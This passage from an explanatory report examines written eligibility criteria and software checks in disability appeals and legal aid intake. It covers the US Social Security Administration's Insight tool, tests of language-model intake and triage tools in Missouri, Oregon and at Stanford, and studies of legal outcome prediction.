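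The Council then used the tree to write an electronic questionnaire, the Appeals Case Analysis Tool, which its staff began using in March 2008. Before that, staff wrote their analyses on many different forms, mostly in free text. The questionnaire grew to more than 500 questions, but each case needs only some of them, and the tool fills in information the agency already has from earlier stages. The agency built similar tools for the state examiners who make the first decision and for the judges who hold hearings.

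The answers also showed the Council which of its policies were badly written. Staff could count how often judges made each kind of error and display the results as a heat map, a table in which darker cells mark more frequent errors. If one judge often made a mistake that others avoided, the Council offered that judge training. If nearly all judges made the same mistake, the policy was probably unclear. Glaze and colleagues report that staff made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual.

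They also report that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that skipped parts of the path but usually still led to an acceptable result. Someone who looked only at final outcomes would have missed most of these shortcuts until one led to a wrong decision.

A smaller body can copy this method without the 500 questions. If its caseworkers record an answer for each criterion, it can see after a few months which criterion they disagree about most and rewrite that one first.

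### Insight

In January 2017, the Appeals Council's staff began piloting Insight, software that checks the text of disability decisions for roughly 30 quality issues, according to Glaze and colleagues. It extracts the findings and reasons from a decision, combines them with the agency's data about the claimant, and applies both hand-written rules and statistical models. For example, if a judge relies on a rule for people over a certain age, Insight can compare the rule with the claimant's recorded date of birth. It then shows a warning, called a flag, with a link to the relevant policy. It does not decide any part of the case or suggest a remedy.

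The earlier work made this much easier. Because every decision followed the five steps in a standard template, the software could predict where each finding would appear. Staff had also spent years clarifying policies, so users were more likely to agree with the flags. Lawyers with technical skills did much of the development, and experienced lawyers labelled the examples the models learned from.

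The best evidence on Insight comes from an internal study of about 50,000 cases, covering the first five months when all the Council's analysts could use it. Analysts review a judge's decision and recommend what the Council should do. An appeals judge or officer then decides, and can return poor work to the analyst.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
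| Cases returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Average processing time | 4.7 days shorter | |

These are large differences, but analysts chose whether to use the software, and did so in 55% to 60% of cases. More careful analysts may have used it more often. Suppose careful analysts have 10% of their cases returned and the others 25%, whether or not they use Insight. If careful analysts handle 80% of the cases done with Insight and 25% of those done without it, the return rates will be 13% with Insight and 21% without it. That is almost exactly the gap in the study, even though the software has no effect in this example.

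The choice of cases could also distort the comparison, because Insight did not work on partially favourable decisions or dismissals, and analysts could skip it on any case that looked awkward. The agency could have avoided both problems by randomly choosing which analysts got the software first. Higher error counts are also ambiguous, since an analyst who accepts a false flag records one more error.

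A second study looked at two kinds of flag and found that more than 86% of those flags were correct. That figure doesn't count the errors Insight missed. One user told auditors that Insight had not flagged several legal errors he found in a decision.

#### What the audit found missing

By 2019 the agency had spent over $3.4 million on Insight. Its Office of the Inspector General found that the agency could not show whether the software was meeting its goals. Appeals staff had stopped tracking the software's performance after the first five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work.

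The gap was wider at the hearing level, where decision writers draft decisions for judges. The agency had extended Insight to these writers, hoping that the Appeals Council would send fewer cases back. It recorded which flags came up most and counted 6,636 uses by the writers between April and August 2018, including repeat uses on the same decision. It did not compare decisions written with and without Insight, or track how many the Council sent back. In February 2019 the agency told the auditors that using Insight could not guarantee fewer returned cases, because too many other factors were involved.

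The most serious omission was that the office in charge of disability policy had never reviewed the flags to confirm that they matched the policy, though other staff had checked them. If a flag misstates the policy, every user gets the same wrong prompt, much as English caseworkers all followed mistaken guidance on exceptional funding in 2013. The agency agreed to the auditors' recommendations to measure results, decide whether appeals analysts should have to use Insight, and have the policy office review the flags.

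The auditors also surveyed 633 staff with access to Insight, of whom 302 replied. Among the 274 who had used it, 80% considered the flags accurate and 74% found them useful. Appeals staff were more likely to say it made them faster (75) than slower (15), but among hearing staff seven said faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that most of the feedback came after the draft was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. A body that wants caseworkers to welcome its checks should run them while the caseworker is still writing.

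#### How the agency uses Insight now

By September 2018 every decision writer at the Social Security Administration had access to Insight, and the agency required them to use it for fully favourable decisions. The agency's inventory of AI systems (Social Security Administration, 2024) describes real-time alerts that let staff fix problems before a case goes to a colleague or the claimant. The *Phase One Report* (2025) from the National Academy of Social Insurance, a non-profit body of experts, confirms that the agency was using Insight both on draft hearing decisions and at the Appeals Council. The agency tells users to treat Insight's output as a starting point and holds them responsible for its accuracy.

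The agency is also planning similar checks elsewhere. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a federally funded project that would flag potential problems in the reasons for decisions, as part of a wider effort to reduce the backlog. No published evaluation yet separates Insight's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it.

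### Safeguards to build into a pathway

Insight checks decisions that someone has already drafted. A pathway can also include checks that run before anyone decides.

#### Deadline alerts

Insight calculates a claimant's last day to ask the Appeals Council for a review, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, and warns staff if the request seems late. US claimants generally have 60 days from receiving a decision, and the agency presumes that they receive it within five days of its date. For a decision dated Thursday 4 June 2026, the 65 days end on Saturday 8 August, so the deadline moves to Monday 10 August.

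A legal charity can use the same calculation to warn an applicant before the deadline passes. Both uses rely on an assumed arrival date for the letter. A claimant can show that hers came later, so staff should check a request that appears late before rejecting it.

#### Conflict-of-interest checks

Lawyers generally cannot act for a tenant against a landlord who is already their client. The pathway should therefore collect the names of the other side and check them against the client list before asking for confidential details. Otherwise the firm may learn things about the tenant that it cannot use and should not know.

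Exact name matching can miss a conflict, because the landlord in the tenancy agreement may be a company owned by an existing client. A tool can suggest matches, but a person should decide whether they are real, since two records for J. Patel may refer to different people. If there is a conflict, the tenant needs the name of another provider and a reminder of any deadline. The firm may be unable to tell her why it cannot help, because that could reveal who its clients are.

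#### Stops for missing evidence

A stop prevents the pathway from producing a result until someone supplies a document or records why it is unavailable. In the heating example, a stop could keep the tool from proposing an answer on "serious risk" until the file shows who lives in the home.

Missing evidence often reflects an applicant's circumstances rather than the strength of her case. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that some disability claimants have few medical records because they have no insurance, live far from a clinic or have been homeless. A stop that waits for records would hold up these people longest. Each stop therefore needs a time limit, after which a caseworker obtains the document or goes ahead without it. For a tenant with a hearing in 12 days, two days might be long enough.

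A similar check can run just before a decision goes out. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. If the file lists each finding as a separate entry, a simple program can check that the letter includes them all and hold it back if any are missing.

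#### Compulsory referral to a person

A written pathway should first check for triggers, such as a time limit, that send an enquiry to a person regardless of the tool's assessment. It should repeat these checks whenever a new document arrives. If the checks came last, a tenant's enquiry that failed the first criterion would never reach them.

The criteria suggest more triggers. The charity could refer a case whenever two documents contradict each other, when the answer depends on an open-textured term and the evidence is mixed, or when an applicant says her situation is unusual. But too many triggers would defeat the purpose, because if 90% of cases go to a caseworker as urgent, the truly urgent ones will wait in the same queue as the rest.

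### Do fixed criteria suppress judgement?

Critics of written criteria worry that caseworkers will stop thinking about the person in front of them, a concern that applies to public services generally. The National Academy of Social Insurance cites a warning about a "cascade of rigidity" in government's use of AI and a call for guidance that explicitly encourages civil servants to use their judgement.

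Under English law, a public body with a discretion, meaning a legal power to choose, must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that it never considers an exception. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970). The ministry could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

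The company lost. Lord Reid held that a ministry dealing with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided the ministry is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry had met this condition by listening to the company's arguments before rejecting them.

A public body may use fixed criteria, and apply them through a tool, if an applicant can still get someone to consider why her case is different. A pathway that automatically refuses applicants without letting them raise anything outside the listed questions would probably be unlawful wherever the body has discretion.

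The rule does not let caseworkers ignore legislation. The English merits regulations exclude an ordinary money claim with a 40% chance of success, so a caseworker who funded one would break the law, however sympathetic the applicant. The author should therefore label each criterion as law or policy. In the heating example, the landlord's duty to repair is law and the three-day guide is policy. Public law does not normally bind a private charity, but trust law has a similar rule against trustees committing in advance to how they will use their discretion.

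#### A recorded exception route

The practical answer to the objection is to let applicants ask for an exception whenever they are refused on policy grounds. The caseworker records which criterion the applicant fails, what is different about the applicant's case, who made the decision and why. Suppose a charity refuses 400 people in a year, 30 of them ask for an exception, and it grants 12. If 8 of the 12 failed the same criterion, such as one that required a written complaint to the landlord, the criterion is probably wrong. The charity should change it and contact the other people it refused for that reason.

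England's exceptional case funding was an exception route, yet it helped almost no immigration applicants in its first year. A body should be suspicious if its own exception route has granted nothing in a year. It should also check who asks for exceptions, because articulate applicants and those with an adviser will find it easier to explain why they are different. Caseworkers can reduce that advantage by considering an exception before every refusal, without waiting for a request.

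Unstructured judgement also has drawbacks. For many years, individual US disability judges granted anywhere from 10% to 90% of claims. Different caseloads may explain some of that range, but a claimant's result clearly depended partly on which judge she got. The Appeals Council's decision tree is a reasonable compromise because it sets the questions but lets the judge answer those that need judgement.

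### Versions of the criteria

Criteria change when the law changes, when money runs short or when an organization adopts new priorities. The Social Security Administration revised its questionnaire twice a year, with each release of its software. Each version of a pathway needs a number, a start date, a short note of what changed and why, and the name of the person who approved it. The record of each decision should include the number of the version used.

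The hardest cases arrive under one version of the criteria and reach a caseworker under the next. Suppose the housing charity decides to give priority to homes with children under five. To make room, version 3 raises the winter guide for everyone else from three days without heating to five, starting on 1 February. A tenant with no children applies on 29 January after four days without heating, and a caseworker opens her file on 3 February. Version 2 would have accepted her when she applied. Under version 3, she would have to wait until five days had passed since she told her landlord, unless the charity counts the days up to the caseworker's decision.

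Before the change, the charity should decide which version applies and on which date the caseworker counts the days. A fair default is to use the version in force when the person applied, unless the new one is better for her. The charity will then have to run two versions side by side for a few weeks, but that is a much smaller problem than having to explain to the tenant that she lost out because of its own backlog.

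Before releasing version 3 of the criteria, staff can run the last 200 closed cases through both the old and new versions and read every case whose result changes. If 18 change, and three of the new refusals are pensioners living alone, the charity has found an effect nobody intended. It can add an exception for them before anyone is affected.

A change in the law may add a branch to a pathway as well as change a number in it. Since October 2025, under rules known as Awaab's Law, social landlords in England have had 24 hours to investigate an emergency hazard and make it safe, and a total loss of heating in winter can count as one. The rules did not cover private landlords when they took effect. The heating pathway therefore needs a new question about who the landlord is, and its three-day guide would be wrong for many council tenants. If a tool uses a language model to apply the criteria,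 the model's instructions have to change on the day the law changes.

Changing a document's format can also cause errors in automated checks. El Cronista reports that in October 2026 the Social Security Administration began replacing the standard decision documents in some fully favourable hearing cases with a shorter notice, and moved the detailed reasoning to a separate worksheet. Insight was built to find each step in the standard template, so a check that looks for a finding in its old place could flag an error that isn't there or miss a real one. Anyone who changes a form should first find out which checks depend on it.

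Old versions of the criteria and pathways are worth keeping even after the last case under them closes. If a court later finds a mistake in one, a body that can search its refusals by version can find everyone affected and invite them to apply again.

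## Having a language model apply the criteria

Code cannot apply terms that require judgment, such as "serious risk", so several legal aid projects use code for the fixed rules and a language model to compare the applicant's own account with the written criteria.

### How the mixed design works

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler applies to the housing charity online at 11pm. The process has five steps:

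1. Code checks the fixed rules. She enters her postcode, household size and income. The charity's limit for a household of two is £2,400 a month and she earns £1,900, so she passes.
2. She describes the problem in her own words: "The boiler packed in and the agent keeps fobbing me off. It's freezing."
3. The program sends her account and the written criteria to the model. It asks whether each criterion is met, not met or unknown, and which of her words support the answer.
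4. Code turns the answers into a result. If she meets every criterion, the tool recommends acceptance. If she clearly fails one, it recommends refusal or, in an accept-only design, passes her to a caseworker. If an answer is unknown, it asks her a question.
5. The program adds her reply to the account and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has a result or reaches a limit on questions.

Her first message leaves out when the boiler failed, when she told the agent and who lives with her. If the tool displays the question "Who lives with you, and does anyone have a health condition?", she will mention the three-year-old with asthma.

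*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes an early test of this design, a housing tool for four legal aid programmes in Missouri. After code had checked the formal requirements, the tool gave OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo the tenant's account and the local programme's intake rules, exactly as staff had written them. The model could generate up to ten follow-up questions before concluding that the tenant did or did not qualify. The tool then showed her the result, for example that she "probably" qualified, along with the programme's phone number and a warning that the tool could be wrong. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* puts the cost at about five cents per use.

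Giving the model all the rules at once makes them easy to update, which matters because a programme's priorities can change from week to week, but a single overall answer does not reliably show which rule decided the case. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a more checkable method, which Stanford students found while building a tool to spot legal defects in eviction notices. Their first version looked for fixed patterns of words, and its accuracy stuck at around 20%. They had more promising results with a language model that followed a written standard for each defect. The standard gave the relevant law, the conditions that should and should not trigger a warning, and the text the model had to quote word for word. A program can check that a quotation appears in the document, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

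### The Missouri housing study

To test their tool, Steenhuis and Westermann used ChatGPT to generate 16 scenarios in which tenants described problems with their landlords, then reworded them to cover common and borderline cases. For each scenario, they decided whether the correct first response under each of three programmes' rules was to accept, refuse or ask a question. The resulting 48 pairs of scenario and rules formed a small reference set, which is a set of cases that experts have already assessed and others can use to test a tool. Eight models answered all 48, which produced 384 results.

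GPT-4-turbo did best. The table compares its answers with those of the experts.

| Experts' answer | Model accepted | Model refused | Model asked a question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Refuse | 2 | 19 | 4 | 25 |
| Ask a question | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Precision is the share of a model's answers of one kind that are correct. GPT-4-turbo refused 20 pairs and was right about 19, so its precision for refusals was 95%. Recall is the share of cases needing a particular answer that get it. The experts had marked 25 pairs for refusal and the model refused 19 of them, so its recall was 76%.

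A model can improve one of these figures at the expense of the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only seven pairs, all correctly, which gave it 100% precision but only 28% recall. The F1 score combines the two figures and stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For GPT-4-turbo's refusals, this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.76 ÷ (0.95 + 0.76), or 0.84. The model scored 0.86 on acceptances and 0.57 on questions. Averaging the three scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each group, gives 0.82. The other seven models scored between 0.56 and 0.69.

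### What the average hides

The F1 score doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. Across all eight models, Steenhuis and Westermann counted three wrongful refusals, 49 wrongful acceptances and 83 needless questions. A needless question takes the tenant only a minute to answer, but staff may never discover a wrongful refusal.

The models made only three wrongful refusals in 384 results, partly because they rarely refused anyone. Six of the eight models wrongly refused nobody, but together those six correctly refused only 53 of the 150 pairs that the experts had marked for refusal. A tool that answered "maybe" to everyone would never wrongly refuse anyone, but it would save staff no time.

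GPT-4-turbo was more useful because it refused more often, and it wrongly refused only one of the 23 pairs it should have accepted. That is about 4%, but 23 pairs are too few to establish a rate, since one more mistake would have doubled it. The mistake came under the rules for eastern Missouri, where the model had its best F1 score, 0.94. A manager who looked only at F1 scores would have worried about mid-Missouri, where the model scored 0.69 but made no wrongful refusals.

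Precision also depends on what share of applicants meet the criteria. More than half the pairs in the test called for refusal. Suppose instead that 1,000 people use the tool, 800 of them meet the criteria, and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would wrongly refuse about 35 of the 800 and correctly refuse 152 of the other 200. Its precision for refusals would fall from 95% to 81%, so nearly one refusal in five would be wrong.

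#### When the experts were wrong

GPT-4-turbo's answers differed from the experts' on nine pairs. Steenhuis and Westermann examined these and found that two were their own mistakes. In one, a landlord had written an angry letter threatening to throw out a tenant with a support animal, and the experts had marked the case for refusal. The model instead generated questions about which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had gone to court. This was the better response because the programme accepts tenants in Kansas City who are at risk of eviction, even before a court case begins.

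In a third pair, the rules were unclear about whether "risk of eviction" covers someone who has already been evicted. The model made mistakes in the other six. For example, it overlooked a rule that a claim for a security deposit had to exceed $300, and it failed to connect a support animal with disability discrimination.

The experts rechecked only the pairs on which they and the model disagreed, so if both had misread a rule in the same way, the result would still count as correct. An organization using this method should also recheck a sample of the agreements.

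#### Whole conversations

The 48 pairs tested only the model's first response. To test whole conversations, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 11 more scenarios, played tenants who gave information a little at a time, and asked a supervising lawyer at one of the programmes to review the transcripts. The lawyer judged the overall result correct in eight of the 11 and found that the tool had missed useful questions in seven. He still gave the tool full marks for satisfaction, which suggests that satisfaction scores are a poor way to find missing questions.

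Newer models have long since replaced all eight, so their scores are little guide to how current models would perform. The ranking was doubtful even at the time, because Steenhuis and Westermann had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which may explain why it beat the newer GPT-4o. A body choosing a model today should run its own test, and it can use this study's method.

### Follow-up questions and the FETCH classifier

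Steenhuis later built FETCH, a tool that sorts a person's legal problem into one of 244 categories so that a referral service can find a suitable lawyer. This is easier than applying criteria, but it also depends on getting the right facts. FETCH combines the votes of three inexpensive language models, a keyword search and an older classifier. In *That's So FETCH* (2025), Steenhuis tested it on 419 real enquiries that staff at the Oregon State Bar, the state's professional body for lawyers, had already classified.

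FETCH, which could suggest two categories for each enquiry, scored 97%, compared with about 87% for each of the three models alone. Staff had given about 300 of the enquiries only one of 15 broad labels, which made the test easier than it sounds. Steenhuis again found probable human mistakes (four) among the cases where FETCH and the staff disagreed.

*On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) tested whether FETCH could discover a fact that the applicant had left out. The test used 200 "flip" scenarios, each with an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category. In one, a person writes that she has hurt her knee, which sounds like a personal injury claim. The hidden fact is that she did it while stocking shelves at her part-time job, which makes it a workers' compensation claim. If FETCH asked a question that the hidden fact would answer, the test program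 supplied the fact and FETCH classified the problem again.

FETCH asked such a question in 138 of the 200 scenarios, or 69%. The new fact corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four correct ones wrong, and Steenhuis and Harvey take this ratio as evidence that the questions help. However, they count another 26 scenarios as neutral because FETCH kept its original category, even though the hidden fact should have changed it. FETCH reached the expected final category in 90 scenarios, which is 65% of those where it asked the right question and 45% of all 200. In four employment scenarios, FETCH was told that the person had a hearing before a state agency but did not use this fact. A test should therefore score separately whether a tool asks a good question and whether it uses the answer.

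The results also varied greatly by subject. FETCH asked the right question in all 20 scenarios about drink-driving and licence suspension, but in only two of the 20 about domestic violence. In one of the domestic violence scenarios, the applicant asked for advice on separating from a partner, and the hidden fact was that the partner had cut off the applicant's access to their bank account. People may be reluctant to volunteer such facts, or may not realise that they matter legally. Specialists in family law therefore recommend asking about violence in every family case, but FETCH had no instruction to do so.

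#### Better instructions or a better model

Before the flip test, Steenhuis and Harvey had tried to improve the questions by rewriting the models' instructions. Staff in Oregon had complained about legal jargon, duplicate questions and questions that the applicant had already answered. In the second rewrite, they told the models to explain legal terms and gave examples of bad questions. A small language model used to grade the questions passed 84% of the question sets written under the first rewrite and 90% of those written under the second.

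An experienced lawyer who compared 146 question sets from the two versions disagreed. She preferred the first version 79 times and the second 64 times, with three undecided, and said she usually liked neither. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest that the extra rules helped the questions score well but made them sound less natural. An automated judge is still useful for quickly checking whether a change has broken something, but people who do intake work should decide whether the questions are good.

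The researchers then replaced the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, with the full GPT-5 for writing and merging questions, which they expected to cost the Oregon State Bar about $300 more a year. Staff were very happy with the result and said the questions were clearer and more relevant. Their comments are the only evidence of this improvement, because the researchers did not run the flip scenarios with the weaker model. Trying the stronger model was still sensible, since $300 is very little for a service that handles about 100,000 enquiries a year.

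### Prototypes and services in use

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a housing intake prototype that students built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California. Code controlled the basic eligibility questions, and a language model asked about the housing problem. On 16 invented scenarios, the prototype agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time and did not turn away any eligible clients. It sent a case to staff when the tenant's income was slightly too high but a disability might qualify her for an exception.

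The prototype was weaker when a tenant had two problems. In one scenario, its summary focused on an eviction and did not highlight the mould in the home, which might have supported a separate claim. An early version also asked about a court date that the tenant had already given.

A later Stanford class built five prototypes with three legal aid partners in the first half of 2026, and Hagan and Al Haider report that none was ready for public use by that summer. Each team had a working version within weeks and spent most of the remaining time on testing. For a telephone intake tool, the partner's paralegals ran the most useful tests. They found that the Spanish version had broken down and that the tool sent some cases to the wrong place and rejected people too early. Tests with invented callers and fellow students had not revealed these problems.

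Some tools have reached the public. The Missouri tool went live in early 2025 as an optional check on a tenants' help website. Tenants can call the programme whatever the tool predicts. The Virginia Legal Aid Society uses FETCH in its telephone intake. The Oregon State Bar's Lawyer Referral Service uses it online and promises to match people with a lawyer in three to four minutes. It also offers a phone line for those who would rather talk to someone.

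For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed staff, suppliers and experts in autumn 2025 and found that some legal services organisations had built or were building tools, while others did not know where to start. The published results for the Missouri, FETCH and Stanford tools measure agreement with experts, but do not show how many real applicants the tools wrongly discourage. Steenhuis acknowledges that he did not measure whether faster referral led to better outcomes.

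### Recurring failures and their remedies

#### Facts the applicant did not know to mention

People who don't know the law leave out legally relevant facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LexPilot* with eight law students and eight students from other subjects. Each read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if asking for legal help. The law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the other students included 68.1% in descriptions that were nearly as long. These were calm students describing someone else's problem, so the figures may not hold for a tenant facing eviction.

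Real enquiries can contain even less information. Kuk and Harasta analysed 3,847 questions that people sent to a Czech legal advice service's AI tool in 2023 (*LLMs & Legal Aid*, 2025). Half were no longer than 117 characters, and about 70% gave no facts about the person's situation. The percentage is approximate because a language model classified the questions and nobody checked its work. Many of these people also wanted general information rather than someone to take on a case.

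Newer models still struggle to ask for missing facts. LexPilot gave ten models incomplete accounts of 432 Chinese cases and told them to ask for more information. The best, Claude Opus 5, asked no useful questions in about 26% of the consultations, even with two attempts.

Poor questions can also make a model's predictions less accurate. The researchers measured how well three of the models predicted the court's decision, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 with the incomplete account alone, 0.56 after questions that brought out the missing facts, and 0.39 after questions that did not. The other two models showed the same pattern.

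Developers can fix this by writing the most important questions into the code, so that every applicant gets them whatever the model does. The housing charity could ask every tenant about court dates, health conditions and who lives in the home. A family law service could ask everyone about safety, explain why it is asking, and let people skip the question or speak to a person. The model can then ask about whatever is still unclear. To avoid useless questions, the program can require the model to name the criterion each question would help to settle.

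#### Ambiguous rules

A model cannot correctly apply a rule if the people who wrote it have not decided what it means. The lawyer who reviewed the Missouri conversations noticed that the tool did not recognise how serious flimsy doors and locks could be. The rules had left "severity" to be judged from experience.

Experienced people disagree too. In the eviction notice project, two reviewers labelled the same invented notices and disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model, so no model could have matched both of them on every notice.

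The body should therefore compare its own experts' answers, as it did when drafting the criteria, before concluding that the tool is at fault. Suppose two caseworkers assess 40 files and disagree on eight, five of them because the caseworkers differ on whether "risk of eviction" includes a verbal threat. A senior lawyer can decide this and add a sentence to the criterion, and the caseworkers can then reassess those five files. The other three disagreements may reflect real differences of judgement, so the tool should refer similar cases to a person.

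Disagreement between models can also help find unclear criteria. Steenhuis suggests sending enquiries on which FETCH's cheap models disagree to a stronger model. A legal aid body could send them to a caseworker instead and keep a list of the criteria involved. However, models, like caseworkers, can agree on a wrong reading.

#### Answers that change with wording

Two applicants with the same facts may get different answers because they describe those facts differently. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 models and 461 Chinese and US cases. Another language model played the client in four styles: cooperative, deferential, withdrawn and confrontational. The facts and the client's beliefs stayed the same, but the style changed how much the client volunteered.

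The models gathered less information and reasoned less well when the client was deferential or withdrawn. They did much better with confrontational clients, almost as well as with cooperative ones. A frightened tenant who gives one-word answers could therefore get a worse assessment than one who argues, even though she may need more help.

The models also tended to adopt the client's view of the case. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts and invented nothing, but addressed none of the legal issues the experts had listed. It accepted the client's theory that his employer had underpaid his wages, without first checking whether his contract or company policy entitled him to the bonus. In another case, a withdrawn client gave vague answers about a photograph published online, and Kimi-K2.6 treated the missing facts as if they supported her claim.

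One remedy is to separate collecting the facts from applying the criteria. The tool first records the facts in a fixed form, such as "boiler failed: 2 November; landlord told: 3 November, by text; health conditions: unknown". Unknown facts stay marked as unknown, and each entry shows whether it is supported by a document or only by the applicant's account. The applicant checks the record, and the model then applies the criteria to the record instead of to her original message.

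A record also helps keep a model from losing facts during a long conversation. One of the Stanford prototypes interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters to their landlords. It could lose a request made early in the interview, such as permission to keep a support animal, and write a fluent letter that omitted it. The students changed the tool to store each important fact as the tenant gave it and to write the letter from the stored facts.

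The body can test whether the style of an account changes the tool's recommendation. Staff take 30 closed files and rewrite each account in three ways, for example as a brief message, a rambling one and an angry one, without changing the facts. If the recommendation changes in six of the 30 files, the tool is responding to style in a fifth of them. Staff should also test accounts that leave out facts, where the tool should respond with a question.

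#### Applicants who learn what to say

In tests of the Stanford telephone tool, callers who sensed that it was about to reject them began to give it false information. The students then changed the tool so that it could not reject anyone. It now marks a caller as probably eligible or ineligible, and a person reviews the result. This gives callers less reason to lie and protects honest callers from the tool's mistakes. Some callers may still lie because they expect a better mark to help them.

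Applicants can also infer a tool's criteria from its questions. If it asks "Have you been without heating for more than three days?", most people will realise that "yes" is the better answer. "When did the heating stop working?" reveals less about the criterion and produces a date that staff can compare with the tenant's texts. The tool should also not tell an applicant that refusal is likely and then let her change one answer until the result improves. If she corrects an answer, it should keep both versions so that a caseworker can ask why.

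An applicant who has learned what to say may still be telling the truth. A tenant may hear from a neighbour that the charity considers children's health, and then mention her son's asthma for the first time. Her second account is more accurate than her first, and a caseworker who distrusts every late addition would penalise the people who knew least about the law at the start.

The body should therefore check the facts that decide a case, and apply the same checks to everyone. In the heating case, it might ask for the date of the tenant's first text and a photograph of a thermometer. If she can't provide them, a caseworker can phone her. Staff can also look for sudden changes across all applications. If the share of tenants reporting exactly four days without heating rises from 5% to 30% in a month, applicants have probably learned about the three-day guide. A cold spell or a failed boiler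 in a large block could have the same effect, so staff should look at the files before they accuse anyone.

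## Estimating the prospects of success

Checking whether a case meets written criteria is different from forecasting whether it will win. The tenant with the broken boiler may meet all five of the charity's criteria and still lose in court because the judge believes the landlord's account of a repair visit. An experienced caseworker can determine whether she meets the criteria on the day she applies, but nobody can know whether a forecast was right until the case ends, perhaps a year later.

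The two tasks therefore need different data. A tool that checks criteria needs the criteria, the applicant's file and a reference set for testing. Developers of a tool that forecasts results need thousands of finished cases, each with its outcome and the file as it stood when someone had to decide whether to take the case. A charity that closes 150 cases a year would need 20 years to collect 3,000, and the law would change in that time.

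One result also reveals very little about a forecast's accuracy. If a tool gives a case a 70% chance of success and the client loses, the estimate may still be right, since three in ten such cases should fail. Only the results of many cases can show whether the tool's estimates are accurate.

### How outcome prediction works

The first successful programs used very little information. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest between a program and a group of legal experts to predict the US Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term. The program used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what type of party was appealing. It got 75% of the cases right, while the experts, answering individually, got 59%.

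Later programs worked on the text of judgments. A classifier of this kind counts words and short phrases in thousands of cases and gives each a weight based on how often it appears in cases that won or lost. For a new case, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases in the text. Anyone can read the list of weights, which makes the program easy to check, but counting phrases ignores most of what a sentence means.

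Language models can use whole documents. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to get a prediction from a language model. Developers can give the model similar past cases, have it apply the legal rule to the facts to reach a conclusion, or set up a simulated court in which several models argue the case. They can also train a model further on past decisions, as Stiglitz did with Supreme Court cases since 2010.

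Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used a language model to answer fixed questions about each document in a US civil case, such as who was suing and what they wanted. They then found the earlier cases with the most similar documents and recorded how often the plaintiff, the person suing, had won. A statistical model used 98 such details to estimate the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement. The results of similar cases were the most useful information, as they often are for an experienced lawyer.

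### What recent studies found

The table compares these two studies with *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), which predicted the results of individual claims in the UK Employment Tribunal. Its score is the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes. The figure of 0.22 assumes that the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the full collection.

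| Study | Cases in the test | Best tool | Same guess every time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lera and colleagues | 20,545 US civil cases | 61% correct | 45% ("settlement") | Not tested |
| Watson and colleagues | 1,128 tribunal claims | 0.62 | About 0.22 ("loss") | 0.51 |
| Stiglitz | 56 US Supreme Court cases | 82% correct | 73% ("reverse") | 76% correct |

Lera and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They trained their model on the earliest 80% of 102,721 cases, tested it on the latest 20%, and used only documents filed before each case ended. Forecasts that put the chance of a win or a loss above 90% were right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in 20 produced such a forecast. Adding details about the facts, the judge and the law firms to basic information raised accuracy from 58% to 61%, but did not improve it for the hardest cases. Among cases of the same length,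 forecasts did not become more certain as documents accumulated, so asking for more paperwork may not make the outcome of a doubtful case easier to predict.

Watson and colleagues had a collection of 33,158 claims. They compared programs with two specialists in employment law, and both the programs and the specialists had only a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim. A lawyer who has met the client and read the contract has far more information, so the study doesn't show that a tool would do better than such a lawyer.

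The Supreme Court result rests on only 56 cases. The model got 46 right, five more than it would have by always answering "reverse". Its 82% accuracy also depended on transcripts of the oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers. Without them, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly below the 73% for always answering "reverse". A body deciding whether to fund an appeal has no transcript yet, so the 71% figure is the relevant one.

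General-purpose language models did worse in some of these tests. In the tribunal study, one such model scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on cases that had divided the judges. Their answers matched the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time and matched each other more often.

Newer systems are much better forecasters in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people with exceptional forecasting records, though it has to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. The forecasting questions were not about legal cases, so a legal aid body would still have to test a new model on its own case files.

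### Why a high score can mislead

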